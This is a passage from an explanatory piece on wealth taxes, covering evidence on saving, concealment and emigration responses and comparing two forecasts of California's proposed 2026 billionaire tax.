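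A model fitted to these results gave increases of 30% and 65% after 30 years. These figures are extrapolations, and the data can't fully separate saving from concealment. Banks and brokers reported most assets, but owners reported their own unlisted shares, private businesses and foreign holdings. Few people declared wealth just below the threshold, which suggests that concealment was modest. The study covers people who were already rich, so it cannot show whether the tax deterred anyone from trying to become rich.

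Evidence from Norway suggests the opposite. When the tax office adopted a new statistical model for valuing homes, assessed values differed sharply across geographic boundaries, so similar households on opposite sides faced different wealth taxes. *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (Ring, 2024) found that each extra krone of wealth tax raised yearly financial saving by 3.76 kroner, enough to cover later wealth taxes too. One explanation is that people who want a certain sum for later have to save more when a tax takes part of it. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, most of the financial data came from banks and other third parties, and households did not cluster at the tax threshold.

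Norway's tax starts at about $190,000 of net wealth, so Ring's households were mostly far less rich than those at the top in Denmark. A family saving toward a retirement target may well save more when taxed, but people who already have more than they will ever spend have no such target. The Danish study attributes much of the response at the top to what people want to leave behind. Its result is the closer guide for a tax on billionaires, though Danish fortunes of the 1980s were much smaller. *Saving Effects of a Real-Life Imperfectly Implemented Net Wealth Tax*, by Alstadsæter, Bjørneby and colleagues, shows that Norway's practical compromises in valuing different assets also affect how strongly people respond.

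When a wealth tax is local, people moving can affect taxable wealth more than changes in saving or concealment do. In 2021 the northern Norwegian municipality of Bø cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 0.35%, the Cato Institute reports. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023), a World Inequality Lab paper on the reform, estimated that taxable wealth there rose by 66.6% for each percentage point cut, or about a third for this half-point cut. Most of the gain came from wealthy people moving in from elsewhere in Norway, which did not increase the country's total wealth.

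Colombia's wealth tax shows how much tax design can encourage concealment. In 2010 anyone who declared less than a billion pesos, about $520,000, owed nothing. At a billion the tax was 1% of all declared wealth, and at five billion it was 6%. A person with 1.005 billion pesos could save about 10 million by hiding just over 5 million. Londoño-Vélez and Avila-Mahecha (2024), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation*, compared tax returns from before and after the reform and found taxpayers clustered just below the threshold. The person at the margin declared about a sixth less than they would have without the tax. They calculate that such responses immediately cost Colombia up to 20% of the extra revenue it expected.

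Nobody can rearrange a fortune that quickly, so Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha interpret the response as misreporting. People exaggerated debts and understated business assets that no bank reported. The crowding lasted for at least two years after the tax expired, apparently because people feared that declaring more wealth would invite an audit or a future tax. Matching tax records to the Panama Papers, leaked files of a Panamanian law firm, also showed that the wealthiest responded to higher rates by moving assets into offshore companies. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (2021), estimated that two-fifths of the richest 0.01% evaded tax and hid a third of their wealth abroad. Compliance rose substantially when the government strengthened enforcement.

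Holtzblatt's review of studies from six countries found that a 1% wealth tax reduces declared wealth by between 8% and 43%. The largest reduction was in Switzerland, where banks don't report to the tax office. If the response is proportional to the rate, so that each percentage point of tax reduces declared wealth by b%, revenue peaks at a rate of 50/b per cent. This is 6.3% for the smallest reduction and 1.2% for the largest. Holtzblatt did not think a proportional response was plausible at high rates. She estimated the revenue from a plan with a 10% top rate, which by her centre's usual rule would eventually have reduced declared wealth above $250 million by 80%. She capped the reduction at 32% and forecast that the plan would raise $6.8 trillion over ten years. Much of that forecast depends on the cap, which can't be tested against any country's experience.

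### Why most countries gave up their wealth taxes

Twelve OECD countries had a yearly wealth tax in 1990, and four have one now: Norway, Spain, Switzerland and Colombia. Michel and Edwards argue that the others learned from failure. Wealth taxes typically raised about 0.2% of GDP. Austria ended its tax in 1994, mainly because of the cost of collecting the data and the burden on companies. Finland and Sweden found theirs easy to avoid. Ireland's lasted from 1975 to 1978. Germany's tax lapsed in 1997 after the constitutional court objected that it treated different kinds of asset unequally. Several governments also worried that the wealthy would leave.

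Supporters reply that these taxes failed because they exempted too much. Most European countries exempted business assets if the owner helped manage the business, and Boll and colleagues point out that this shelters the vast majority of billionaires' wealth. Most countries also exempted pensions and taxed homes lightly. France exempted art, antique cars and stocks of wine. Thresholds of $1 million or less also drew in people with a house and some savings. Piketty thinks this combination destroyed public support in France, because voters saw the tax falling on millionaires and missing billionaires.

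Exemptions explain the low revenue better than any other single cause, since a tax that omits most of the largest fortunes cannot raise much from them. But a broad tax might not survive, because governments granted many of the exemptions to solve valuation and cash problems that any new tax would face. Michel and Edwards expect lobbyists to win similar exemptions in the United States. Saez, who supports a broad tax, gave unpaid advice on the design of California's initiative, which is meant to close the usual gaps by covering almost all assets worldwide.

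Tax offices are also better informed than they were in the 1990s. A 2010 law requires foreign banks to report accounts held by American residents. Information from banks makes a large difference to compliance. Americans accurately report 96% of their interest and dividends, which banks also report to the tax office, but less than half of their earnings from businesses they run alone, which nobody else reports. But a billionaire's most valuable asset is often a private company, and no bank can report what that is worth.

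The nearest precedent for a wealth tax with few payers is Colombia's, which covered 0.2% of adults in 2017. It exempted part of the value of the family home and shares in domestic companies, and it never raised more than 0.27% of GDP.

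## Estimating how many wealthy people will move away

Several governments that gave up their wealth taxes feared that the rich would emigrate. Economists have since measured how many people leave when a tax on wealth rises, and forecasters can use their results to estimate revenue. The results differ by a factor of ten or more, so a forecaster's main task is to find the study whose people, border and tax most resemble those in the forecast.

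### The rate that moving alone would allow

Let e be the semi-elasticity of taxable wealth when people respond only by moving. If e is 10, a 1% yearly wealth tax reduces taxable wealth by about 10%.

Call the base Z and the tax rate τ. A small increase dτ collects an extra Z × dτ from the wealth already there. It also drives away wealth of e × Z × dτ, and the government loses the existing rate τ on that. The net gain is:

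Z × dτ × (1 − e × τ)

This is positive until τ reaches 1/e, so if moving is the only response:

revenue-maximising wealth tax = 1 / e

With e at 10, the value that Boll and colleagues use, revenue peaks at a tax of 10% a year.

That figure depends on the formula's assumption that each extra percentage point of tax drives away 10% of the remaining wealth, so about 63% of the base would be gone at a 10% rate. If each point instead removed 10% of the original base, revenue would peak at 5%, in line with the 50/b rule used earlier for declared wealth. The two versions nearly agree at a 1% rate, which is close to the rates most studies observe.

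People who leave also stop paying their other taxes. If those taxes equal a share t₀ of their wealth each year, the peak falls to 1/e − t₀. A yearly tax also shrinks the fortunes of those who stay. Boll and colleagues allow for this with the formula 1/(1 + d + e), where d is the average number of years that owners have been paying. With d at 15 and e at 10, the peak drops from 10% to 3.8%.

### Moves within a country

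Swiss cantons set their own wealth taxes, and people can move between them easily. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compares cantons that changed their rates between 2003 and 2015. A cut of one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43% after six years. To explain the increase, the paper uses individual tax records from Lucerne, which halved its rate in 2009, and neighbouring Bern, which cut its rate by about 14%. By 2015 declared wealth had grown by 33.7 percentage points more in Lucerne than in Bern. People moving in accounted for 24% of the difference, and higher house prices for 21%. About half came from residents who declared more financial assets, most plausibly because they had previously hidden them.

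Boll and colleagues get an e of about 10 by multiplying 43%, the response across all cantons, by 24%, the share of Lucerne's response that came from people moving. Lucerne's response was 187% for each percentage point of tax, and 24% of that would give an e of about 45 and a peak rate of only 2.2%. Brülhart and colleagues prefer the estimate from all cantons because their three ways of measuring Lucerne's response gave quite different results. Only 2.2 of the 33.7 points of Lucerne's response came from people who arrived from abroad. If the same fraction held everywhere, the e for moves across the national border would be about 3.

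Lucerne's tax cut halved the rate but made the tax base only about a third larger, so the tax brought in roughly a third less revenue.

Spain created a similar natural experiment when it brought back its wealth tax and every region except Madrid charged a positive rate. In *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination*, Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2025) used tax records to show that the number of wealthy people declaring residence in Madrid rose by about 7.5% relative to other regions. Boll and colleagues translate this into an e of 8 to 10. An earlier draft, *Paraísos Fiscales, Wealth Taxation, and Mobility* (2021), concluded that most of these moves were evasion.

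Spain's other regions lost six times as much income tax as wealth tax, because people who moved their residence to Madrid filed their whole tax return there. Madrid's income tax revenue rose by 5% and the other regions' fell by about 2.5%, according to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025).

The 2017 US federal tax law capped the deduction for state and local taxes, which raised the tax on million-dollar earners in high-tax states by 3.1% of income relative to low-tax states. *Taxing the Rich* (Young and Lurie, 2022) used federal tax records to follow about 450,000 million-dollar earners a year. The law did not change how many of them moved, but those who moved chose low-tax states slightly more often. California lost about 380 of its 81,000 million-dollar earners, or 0.5%. In an average state, raising the income tax by one percentage point reduces the number of million-dollar earners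 by about 0.3%.

To compare this with a wealth tax, a forecaster has to convert the income tax rate into a wealth tax rate. For someone who lives on a 5% return, one percentage point of income tax equals 0.05% of wealth, so a loss of 0.3% corresponds to an e of about 6. The conversion fits people who live on investments better than people who live on salaries, and the data cover only two years after the reform.

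The estate tax evidence covers much richer people. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2023) studied where members of the Forbes 400 live, and Boll and colleagues cite their finding that a state estate tax reduces the number of them living in the state by 35%. The average rate was 8.25%, charged once. Its yearly equivalent depends on how long a person has to live elsewhere to avoid it. Taking five and twenty years as illustrations, the tax is equivalent to 1.65% a year if five years is enough, which makes e about 21, and e is about 85 if it takes twenty.

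### Moves abroad

Sweden abolished its wealth tax in January 2007, after an unexpected election result. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) compares the richest 2% of households, who had owed the tax, with households between the 80th and 90th percentiles, who had not. After the repeal, the richest group became 30% less likely to leave, but only about one in 600 of them had been leaving each year, so the absolute change was small. Two Danish tax cuts, in 1989 and 1997, produced similar estimates, although Denmark taxed business assets and Sweden exempted most of them.

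These results measure a yearly flow, but a revenue forecast needs the lasting change in the number of wealthy residents. Each additional percentage point of wealth tax raises yearly departures by 0.17% of the wealthy population and lowers arrivals by 0.05%, a net loss of 0.22% a year. The loss does not accumulate forever, because heirs and new entrepreneurs replace people who leave. Jakobsen and colleagues therefore multiply the yearly loss by about eight, roughly half the number of years a person typically stays in the wealthy group, which gives a lasting loss of about 1.8% for each point of tax. Using 0.22 as e would understate the long-run loss eightfold, and using 1.8 in the first year would overstate that year's loss by the same factor.

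About 40% of wealthy Swedes who emigrated returned within five years. The tax that emigrants paid in Sweden fell by 66% in the first year, but five years later it was only about 40% lower.

An owner's departure also affects the business. Employment in a Swedish firm fell by about a third when a wealthy owner moved abroad, mostly because some firms closed. Other companies absorbed 45% of the closed firms, and the average employee of an emigrant's firm lost 4.3% of earnings. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the wealth tax by one percentage point reduces national employment by 0.02% and value added by 0.10% through emigration.

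In 2022 Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and also raised its tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found that the yearly departure rate among households worth more than about $10 million rose from 0.2% to over 2%, while the rate among households worth about $2 million hardly changed. For each percentage point of tax, the departure rate rose about sixty times as much as in Sweden.

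The effect on revenue depends on whether the departures continue. If 2022 was a single burst, an extra 2.5% of these households left in response to a quarter-point increase, which gives an e of 10, the same as in Switzerland and Spain. But the leavers were about twice as rich as those who stayed, so weighting by wealth gives an e of about 20 and a peak rate of 5%. The leavers had paid 2.3% of the previous year's wealth tax revenue. Because the main rate had risen by about 12%, one year of such departures would not cancel the gain, but five or six in a row might.

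Blandhol treats the estimate as an upper bound on the long-run response. Norway also closed a loophole in November 2022, and some people may have left early because they expected it to close. If the strong response continues, her model predicts that wealth tax revenue would eventually fall by more than 80%.

British evidence concerns residents with foreign domicile, whose permanent legal home is abroad and who for years could keep foreign income out of British tax. Blandhol cites a 2025 study by Advani and colleagues that found only a modest rise in departures after a tax increase on wealthy temporary residents. The rise was modest even though these people have usually moved country once already, and Young and Lurie note that foreign-born elites tend to be more sensitive to tax than natives. Britain abolished the special treatment altogether in April 2025, a larger change than the tax increase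 in the study.

### Why the results differ

The last column converts each result to a yearly wealth tax, using the assumptions above.

| People | Tax change | Response | Base lost for each point of yearly wealth tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss taxpayers, all cantons | cantons changed their rates | declared wealth rose 43% per point cut, about a quarter through moving | 10%, of which 3% abroad |
| Wealthy Spaniards | every region but Madrid charged the tax | 7.5% more in Madrid | 8% to 10% |
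| US million-dollar earners | state income tax, one point higher | 0.3% fewer | 6% |
| Forbes 400 members | state estate tax averaging 8.25% | 35% fewer live in the state | 21% or more |
| Richest 2% of Swedes | repeal of a 1.5% tax | 30% fewer departures | 2% |
| Norwegians worth over $10 million | top rate up a quarter-point | departures up from 0.2% to over 2% a year | 10% to 20%, if it was a single burst |

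Distance explains much of the pattern. Moving from Bern to Lucerne or from Valencia to Madrid is easier than leaving the country, because people keep the same language, friends and often the same job. The Swiss estimate for arrivals from abroad is close to the Swedish one, which suggests that a national tax would lose far less of its base to people moving away than a regional tax at the same rate. Norway is the exception, and technology may be part of the reason. Blandhol notes that owners can now run a firm from abroad much more easily than they could when Denmark and Sweden changed their taxes.

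Ties to a workplace matter too, though studies disagree about whether younger people move less. Moretti and Wilson found smaller responses among younger billionaires, as expected if retired owners move more freely than active founders. In Sweden the response hardly varied with age, and in Norway the leavers were as old as the stayers. The evidence on business ties is more consistent. Young and Lurie found that the more business owners earn, the less likely they are to move, and that having school-age children does the most to keep millionaires in place. In Norway, owners who were also chief executives or chaired the board were less likely to leave. The people who move most readily have no spouse, children, home or business to keep them, and few top earners are in that position.

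These ties can weaken. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when offices and schools closed, about 2.6% of New York City's million-dollar earners moved to another state, in addition to the usual number. Higher state tax rates also began to predict departures in that period, which they had not done before.

Enforcement affects how many moves are false. Some Spaniards used a second home to claim a false residence, and officials did little to check. Norway treats people as having left only if they have a permanent home abroad, they spend fewer than 61 days a year in Norway, and neither they nor their close family own a home in Norway. People who left Sweden typically sold their houses the same year, which suggests they really moved. A false move costs the treasury as much as a real one, but auditors can reverse it, so a forecaster should use a lower e for a government that checks residence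 closely.

### A few people who own most of the base

Most of these studies measure thousands of people with a few million dollars each, but revenue from a tax on billionaires may depend on a dozen people. The average response is a poor forecast of the loss when one person owns a large part of the tax base. Suppose 250 people owe the tax, one of them holds a fifth of the wealth, and each has a 10% chance of leaving. The expected loss is 10% of the base, but the actual loss will be about 8% if the richest person stays and 28% if that person leaves. The wealth of California's billionaires is also concentrated, with four people holding about two-fifths of it.

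The size of the response could also vary with wealth. A 1% tax costs someone with $5 million $50,000 a year and someone with $10 billion $100 million a year, while the cost of moving house is similar for both. The people who left Norway were unusually rich, which fits this reasoning. However, the largest fortunes often belong to founders who still run their companies and would find it hard to do so from another country. Because there are so few people at the top, a forecaster should assess each of the largest owners individually and apply an average only to the rest.

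### Turning a study into a revenue forecast

The wealthy residents of an invented country own $500 billion. A 1% wealth tax would raise $5 billion if nobody moved. The table shows what remains in the long run, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the other taxes that leavers stop paying.

| Base lost per point | Leavers paid 1% of wealth in other taxes | Leavers paid 3% of wealth in other taxes |
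|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The tax raises money in every case, but the net amount depends as much on the other taxes that movers stop paying as on the choice of study. Billionaires who report little income pay little income tax, so little of it is lost when they leave. The Spanish regions lost so much because millionaires with large salaries pay a lot of income tax.

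Moving is only one way wealthy people respond to a tax. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that for each extra dollar a Scandinavian wealth tax would raise if nobody changed their behavior, the government loses 22 cents to migration and 54 cents because people who stay save less or hide more. The government keeps 24 cents, so each dollar it gains costs taxpayers about $4.20. Without migration, it would keep 46 cents and the cost would be about $2.20, so migration nearly doubles the cost even though it is the smaller loss.

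### Making departure more expensive

A government can change e by altering what people gain from leaving. An **exit tax** charges an owner's unrealised gains on the day she gives up residence or citizenship. The United States charges 23.8% on the gains of people who renounce citizenship. The owner in the earlier example, with $10 billion of shares and $8 billion of unrealised gains, would owe about $1.9 billion, about the same as nine and a half years of a 2% wealth tax at today's value. The exit tax only brings the bill forward if she planned to sell anyway, but it is a new tax if she planned to hold the shares until death, when the tax on the gain is cancelled under US law.

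Exit taxes again raise the problems of valuing private companies and finding cash for owners who have not sold. They also encourage founders to leave early, since a founder would owe $2.4 million on a gain of $10 million but $238 million after waiting until the gain reached $1 billion. People may hesitate to settle in a country that will tax them for leaving, especially if the tax covers gains from before they arrived. The government can exclude those earlier gains by recording what people's assets are worth when they arrive.

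In Blandhol's model, Norway's wealth tax increase lowers long-run output by 1.3%. Adding a 1% charge on the market value of a departing owner's firm reduces departures, especially among the most productive owners, and turns that loss into a small gain. The model is fitted to the large response of 2022, and no country has tested the result.

Taxing by citizenship removes most of the gain from moving. American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, so moving to Monaco would not free them from a federal wealth tax, and renouncing citizenship would trigger the exit tax. But ordinary emigrants must file returns in their home country for life, and the government has to credit taxes paid abroad and get information from foreign banks. Taxing by citizenship also does not protect state taxes, because moving from New York to Florida does not change a person's citizenship.

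A country can also **keep taxing people for some years after they leave**. Norway does so for three years, but its treaty with Switzerland ends the liability on the first day. Sweden treated emigrants who kept significant economic ties as residents for five years, and it can tax some capital gains for ten years. It also taxed the wealth that emigrants left behind, though officials enforced this weakly. These rules depend on treaties and on information from abroad, and a badly chosen period can encourage the moves it is meant to prevent. Until November 2022, for example, a Norwegian could leave with unrealised gains, return after five years and sell tax-free.

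For a one-time tax, a government can set a **surprise residence date**, which has already passed or is about to pass. Anyone resident on that date owes the tax even if they leave afterwards. California's billionaire tax proposal uses a date about a month after its sponsors published the final text. This method costs little to administer, but Boll and colleagues accept that a government could not keep surprising people with one-time taxes. Owners who expect another one may leave before it comes, and the government would then lose their income tax too.

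Regions can remove the incentive to move by agreeing on a minimum rate, though they give up some control over their own taxes. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that even Madrid, which gained the movers, would collect more in total if all Spanish regions charged the same positive rate. A minimum rate might be enough to prevent moves even if rates above it varied, because they found in a 2021 draft that the smaller differences among the other regions had no effect on where wealthy people lived.

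## Worked case: two forecasts of California's 2026 billionaire tax

In 2026 two groups of economists forecast what California would gain from a one-time tax on its billionaires. One expected about $100 billion, and the other expected a net loss of $39 billion, mainly because billionaires who left would stop paying income tax. Both started from Forbes magazine's list of billionaires and its estimates of their wealth, so most of the gap comes from a few assumptions. Voters rejected the measure, Proposition 40, in November 2026.

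### What the measure would have charged

The tax was 5% of the worldwide net worth of anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and was worth at least $1 billion on 31 December 2026. It left out directly held real estate, pensions and up to $5 million of art, cars and other personal property, according to *Prop 40*, a voter guide from Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Health care would have received 90% of the money, to make up for cuts in federal funding.

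The rate applied to the whole fortune and rose from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.02 billion would have owed 1%, or $10.2 million, and someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. The last $100 million of wealth would have added $55 million to the tax bill, which gave owners near the threshold a strong reason to argue for a low valuation.

The tax was due in April 2027, but owners could pay it in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. That balance would be 80% of the tax after the first payment, then 60%, 40% and 20%, so the charges would total 15% of the original tax.

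### The forecast of $104 billion

Boll and colleagues calculate the revenue in one line:

90% × 5% × $2,307 billion = $104 billion

The $2,307 billion is the wealth of the 250 Californian billionaires on Forbes's list on 1 July 2026. Their wealth grew by 144% over the three years from 2023 to 2025, from $843 billion to $2,055 billion, largely because the AI boom raised the price of technology shares. It grew another 12% in the first half of 2026, ranging from $1.93 trillion to $2.35 trillion during those months. The same formula would have given a forecast between $87 billion and $106 billion, depending on the day used to measure wealth.

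The 90% is based on the assumption that owners will avoid a tenth of the tax, half of that tenth by moving away before the cut-off date. This assumption was not estimated from data. It first appeared in the $100 billion forecast in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* (Galle, Gamage and colleagues, 2026).

Forbes probably misses some of the smaller billionaires. Large fortunes, like top incomes, usually follow a Pareto distribution, so the average wealth of people above any threshold should be a constant multiple of that threshold. For Californians, the multiple is about 4.5 at a threshold of $4.5 billion but almost 9 at $1 billion, which suggests that people are missing from the lower end. Making the multiple constant would require another 368 billionaires, whom nobody has identified, with $615 billion between them. Including them would raise the forecast to $128 billion,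 even if they avoided 20% of the tax.

| Case | Wealth, $ billion | Share avoided | Wealth tax, $ billion | Income tax lost per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 2,307 | 10% | 104 | 0.15 |
| With missing billionaires | 2,957 | 12% | 128 | 0.19 |
| More successful departures | 2,307 | 23% | 89 | 0.51 |
| Both changes | 2,957 | 22% | 115 | 0.56 |

Boll and colleagues also expect $3.7 billion of extra income tax in the main case, because some owners would sell shares to pay the tax. They assume that sales fund a third of the tax, that 80% of the sale price is gain and that California taxes the gain at 13.3%.

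### The forecast of a net loss

Rauh, Jaros and colleagues (2026), in *Net Present Value of the Billionaire Tax Act*, start from the $2.19 trillion in the first $100 billion forecast and remove wealth that they think California could not tax. Their first version went through these steps, which a summary essay, *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, sets out:

| Step | Revenue at 5%, $ billion |
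|---|---|
| All wealth in the first forecast | 109.5 |
| Remove three people who lived elsewhere, and homes | 94.2 |
| Remove six billionaires who announced departures before the cut-off | 67.5 |
| Allow for unannounced departures | about 40 |

Most of the first correction concerns Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who left California in 2020. He accounted for $12.3 billion of the forecast revenue. Boll and colleagues now leave him out too.

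The revised version puts revenue at about $30 billion, with a range of $28 billion to $36 billion. It adds a discount for the chance that courts would strike down part of the tax, and checks the result against studies of how wealthy people respond to taxes. If the calculation still started from $67.5 billion, the discount removed more than half of that amount.

After subtracting lost income tax, the revised forecast is a loss of $38.9 billion in present value (what future money is worth today), compared with $24.7 billion in the first version. The share of simulations that ended in a loss rose from 71% to 85%. The Hoover voter guide still used the first version's figures.

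Rauh and colleagues published the inputs to the first version's 100,000 simulations. Each one drew wealth tax revenue W between $35 billion and $67.5 billion, billionaires' yearly income tax C between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion, and a discount rate r between 1.5% and 4.5%. With amounts in billions, this formula reproduces both the average loss of $24.7 billion and the 71%:

net value = W − (1 − W/94.2) × C/r

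The term in brackets is the share of the wealth tax base that has been lost. The formula assumes that the same share of billionaires' income tax has been lost too. C/r is the value today of receiving C every year forever.

Wealth tax revenue (W) averages $51 billion across the simulation's draws, above the headline $40 billion. With W fixed at $40 billion, the formula gives an average loss of $56 billion. W never exceeds $67.5 billion, so every draw assumes that all six announced departures succeeded legally. The 71% figure therefore does not account for the chance that the state would have won those disputes.

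### How much each disagreement is worth

The next table starts from the forecast of $104 billion and changes one assumption at a time. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last two are alternatives. The first four rows count lost income tax for five years, and the others count it forever at a discount rate of 3%, the middle of the range. The amounts are in billions of dollars. Changing the assumptions in a different order would change the size of each step.

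| Assumption changed | Wealth tax | Lost income tax | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Boll and colleagues) | 104 | 1 | 103 |
| Share prices of January 2026, not July | 92 | 1 | 92 |
| Leave out foreign citizens and homes | 85 | 1 | 84 |
| All six announced departures succeed | 67 | 4 | 63 |
| The six never return | 67 | 28 | 39 |
| Billionaires pay $4.55 billion of income tax a year, not $3.0 billion | 67 | 43 | 24 |
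| Either: unannounced departures double the loss of wealth | 40 | 87 | −47 |
| Or: courts cut the wealth tax to $30 billion | 30 | 43 | −13 |

The second and third rows involve little real dispute, since prices rose between the two forecasts and earlier estimates missed 25 foreign citizens living in California with a combined $132 billion. The revised loss of $38.9 billion is larger than the loss in the last row, so the revised version probably counts more than the six departures. For the loss to be that large at the first version's average income tax and discount rates, about 41% of billionaires' income tax would have to disappear permanently.

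The six people reported to have left California by the cut-off would together have owed $27 billion. Larry Page would have owed about $13 billion of this and Sergey Brin about $12 billion, according to *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026), so the dispute is mostly about these two men. Lists of the other four differ. Munis includes Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, while City Journal instead includes the investor David Sacks, whose reported fortune ranges from $250 million to $2 billion. Both include the director Steven Spielberg, whose representative said he had long planned to move.

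To end their California residence, billionaires had to cut most of their personal and business ties to the state, not just buy a house in Florida. They had 77 days to do so from the first filing of the measure, or about five weeks from its final text. Boll and colleagues think Page might have left in time, since he has reportedly spent little time in California since late December 2025. They doubt that Brin did, because he still works at Alphabet in Silicon Valley and reportedly spends half his time in the state. In their forecast with more departures, they assume that Page, Kalanick, the investor Peter Thiel and the lender Don Hankey all left in time, and the tax still raises $89 billion. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly moved after the cut-off.

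Hoover's guide argues that departing billionaires would not have spent so much fighting the measure if they had been sure of escaping the tax. That spending is some evidence against the guide's own forecast, which assumes that they did escape it by leaving. Brin gave $20 million to a group whose counter-measures would have banned retroactive taxes, though he may also have wanted to prevent future ones.

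**Whether more people left quietly.** Rauh and colleagues assume, from the Swiss evidence, that each percentage point of wealth tax drives away about 10% of the tax base, so a 5% tax would drive away about half. But the Swiss pay their tax every year, and California's was due once. Boll and colleagues instead use state estate taxes, which people also pay once. An average estate tax of 8.25% leads to a 35% loss, which scales down to 21% for a 5% tax. That may still be too high, because it assumes people had plenty of warning.

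Rauh and colleagues expect permanent departures because they do not believe the tax would have been a one-off. The measure would have removed the state constitution's 0.4% limit on taxes on financial and other intangible property, with no date for restoring it. Voters approved California's top income tax rates as a temporary measure in 2012, and the rates are still in force after an extension in 2016.

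Boll and colleagues reply that people would leave for good only if they expected more wealth taxes, and that the forecast counts the departures but not the revenue from those later taxes. This objection is sound. A forecast can combine a one-time tax with temporary departures, or repeated taxes with permanent ones. Combining a one-time tax with permanent departures overstates the loss, unless owners spend decades wrongly expecting another wealth tax.

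**How much income tax billionaires pay.** Both estimates use the state's income tax statistics, which rank people by income, not wealth. Boll and colleagues assume that the wealthiest receive 50% of the income of an equal number of top earners, while Rauh and colleagues use 78.4% in their central case. These different percentages explain most of the gap between the estimates, since $3.0 billion × 78.4/50 is $4.7 billion, near the middle of the $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion range. The 50% figure is better supported because it comes from matching the Forbes 400 to their tax returns. The amount of tax varies widely by year. Boll and colleagues estimate $2.0 billion for 2019 and $4.5 billion for 2021.

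The people who reportedly left also paid far less tax than their share of wealth would suggest. Page and Brin together paid an average of $128 million a year on their Alphabet holdings between 2019 and 2025. Estimating their income tax from their share of the base gives a figure several times higher. City Journal reports an estimate that departures could cost the state nearly $4.5 billion a year, which is more than Boll and colleagues think all Californian billionaires pay in an average year.

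But past payments could understate the loss. If Page had stayed and later sold all his Alphabet shares, worth $244 billion at the end of 2025, California could have collected as much as $32 billion. He has given no sign of planning such a sale, and the tax on the gain from any shares he still held would disappear at his death.

A dollar a year forever is worth $67 today at a discount rate of 1.5% and $22 at 4.5%. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one changes the net result in the table's sixth row from a loss of $18 billion to a gain of $39 billion. The method also favors the case against the tax, because it assumes that each person who left would otherwise have paid Californian tax forever. If the six had stayed rich and in California for, say, another 15 years, the lost tax would total about $19 billion before discounting, compared with $43 billion in that row.

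Boll and colleagues do not adjust their forecast for the risk that the tax loses in court. Each 10 percentage points of probability that judges would strike down the whole tax would lower their expected revenue by about $10 billion. The residence date was an obvious target for a challenge, because a vote in November would have imposed a tax based on where people lived the previous January. Tax lawyers writing in Tax Notes (2026) called that retroactive, and the California Budget & Policy Center expected a challenge with an uncertain outcome. Opponents also argued that one state cannot tax all of a person's worldwide wealth.

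*Correcting the Record* (2026), by three of the four people who wrote the first forecast, answers these objections by arguing that courts have rejected similar ones for more than a hundred years. Leaving litigation out still seems too optimistic for a tax that no state had tried. But a discount of more than half is also a judgement, and it could count the same loss twice, because a ruling against the residence date would mainly help people who had left, and the second forecast already excludes the best-known of them.

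### Other forecasts and the forecasters' interests

The state's own estimate was much vaguer. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), which advises the legislature on the budget, expected the wealth tax to raise "tens of billions" of dollars and thought income tax revenue would likely fall by hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. Its later analysis for voters, *Proposition 40* (2026), described the loss as possible and probably less than $1 billion a year. All four of Boll and colleagues' cases fall below $1 billion, while Rauh and colleagues' assumptions imply a loss of about $1.3 billion a year from the six announced departures alone.

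PolicyEngine, a non-profit that builds public tax calculators, published a step-by-step comparison of the first $100 billion forecast with the one from Rauh and colleagues. It also published a calculator that it updates as share prices move. Boll and colleagues note that PolicyEngine left out the foreign citizens, as did the forecasts it compares. At a 5% rate with 10% avoidance, that omission amounts to about $6 billion.

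Several of the forecasters had a stake in the outcome. Saez advised the campaign, unpaid, on both the tax's design and the forecast. Darien Shanske, a law professor and co-author of the first forecast, helped draft the measure, according to Stanford Law School's *The Politics and Promise of a Billionaire Tax*. On the other side, Joshua Rauh argued publicly against it, including in a debate with Saez in March 2026. These ties and public positions are a good reason to check the forecasters' assumptions, and both groups published enough of their calculations to allow it.

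Neither forecast estimates lost business activity, which Rauh and colleagues think could be large if founders moved. California's share of American start-up investment rose from an average of 48% between 2006 and 2024 to 82% in the first half of 2026, after the measure became public. A few huge investments in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI explain much of the increase, so it is weak evidence about other founders.

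### If the tax had become permanent

Because the case for lasting departures depends on repeated taxes, Boll and colleagues also calculate what a yearly tax would raise. An owner who has paid a tax at rate τ for d years has only (1 − τ)^d of the fortune left, apart from any other changes. If each percentage point of tax also drives away about e% of the base, revenue is roughly proportional to:

τ × (1 − τ)^(d + e)

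Increasing τ raises more revenue until the proportional gain in the rate, 1/τ, equals the proportional loss of base, (d + e)/(1 − τ). Solving for τ gives the earlier formula for the revenue-maximizing rate, 1/(1 + d + e), which is 3.8% when e is 10 and d is 15. The value for d is the average number of years, weighted by wealth, that California's billionaires have been on the Forbes list.

The result depends on both how old the fortunes are and who moves. If AI created many new billionaires and d fell to 5, the peak would rise to 6.3%. If e were 21, the lowest figure implied by the estate tax evidence on the Forbes 400, the peak would fall to 2.7%.

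A yearly tax of 1% would be well below all of these peaks. On the July 2026 base, it would raise $23 billion if nobody responded, and about $20 billion after subtracting the wealth tax and income tax lost when people leave. After decades, once the tax had slowed the growth of fortunes, the yearly gain would be closer to $17 billion at today's level of wealth.

### What could still settle the dispute

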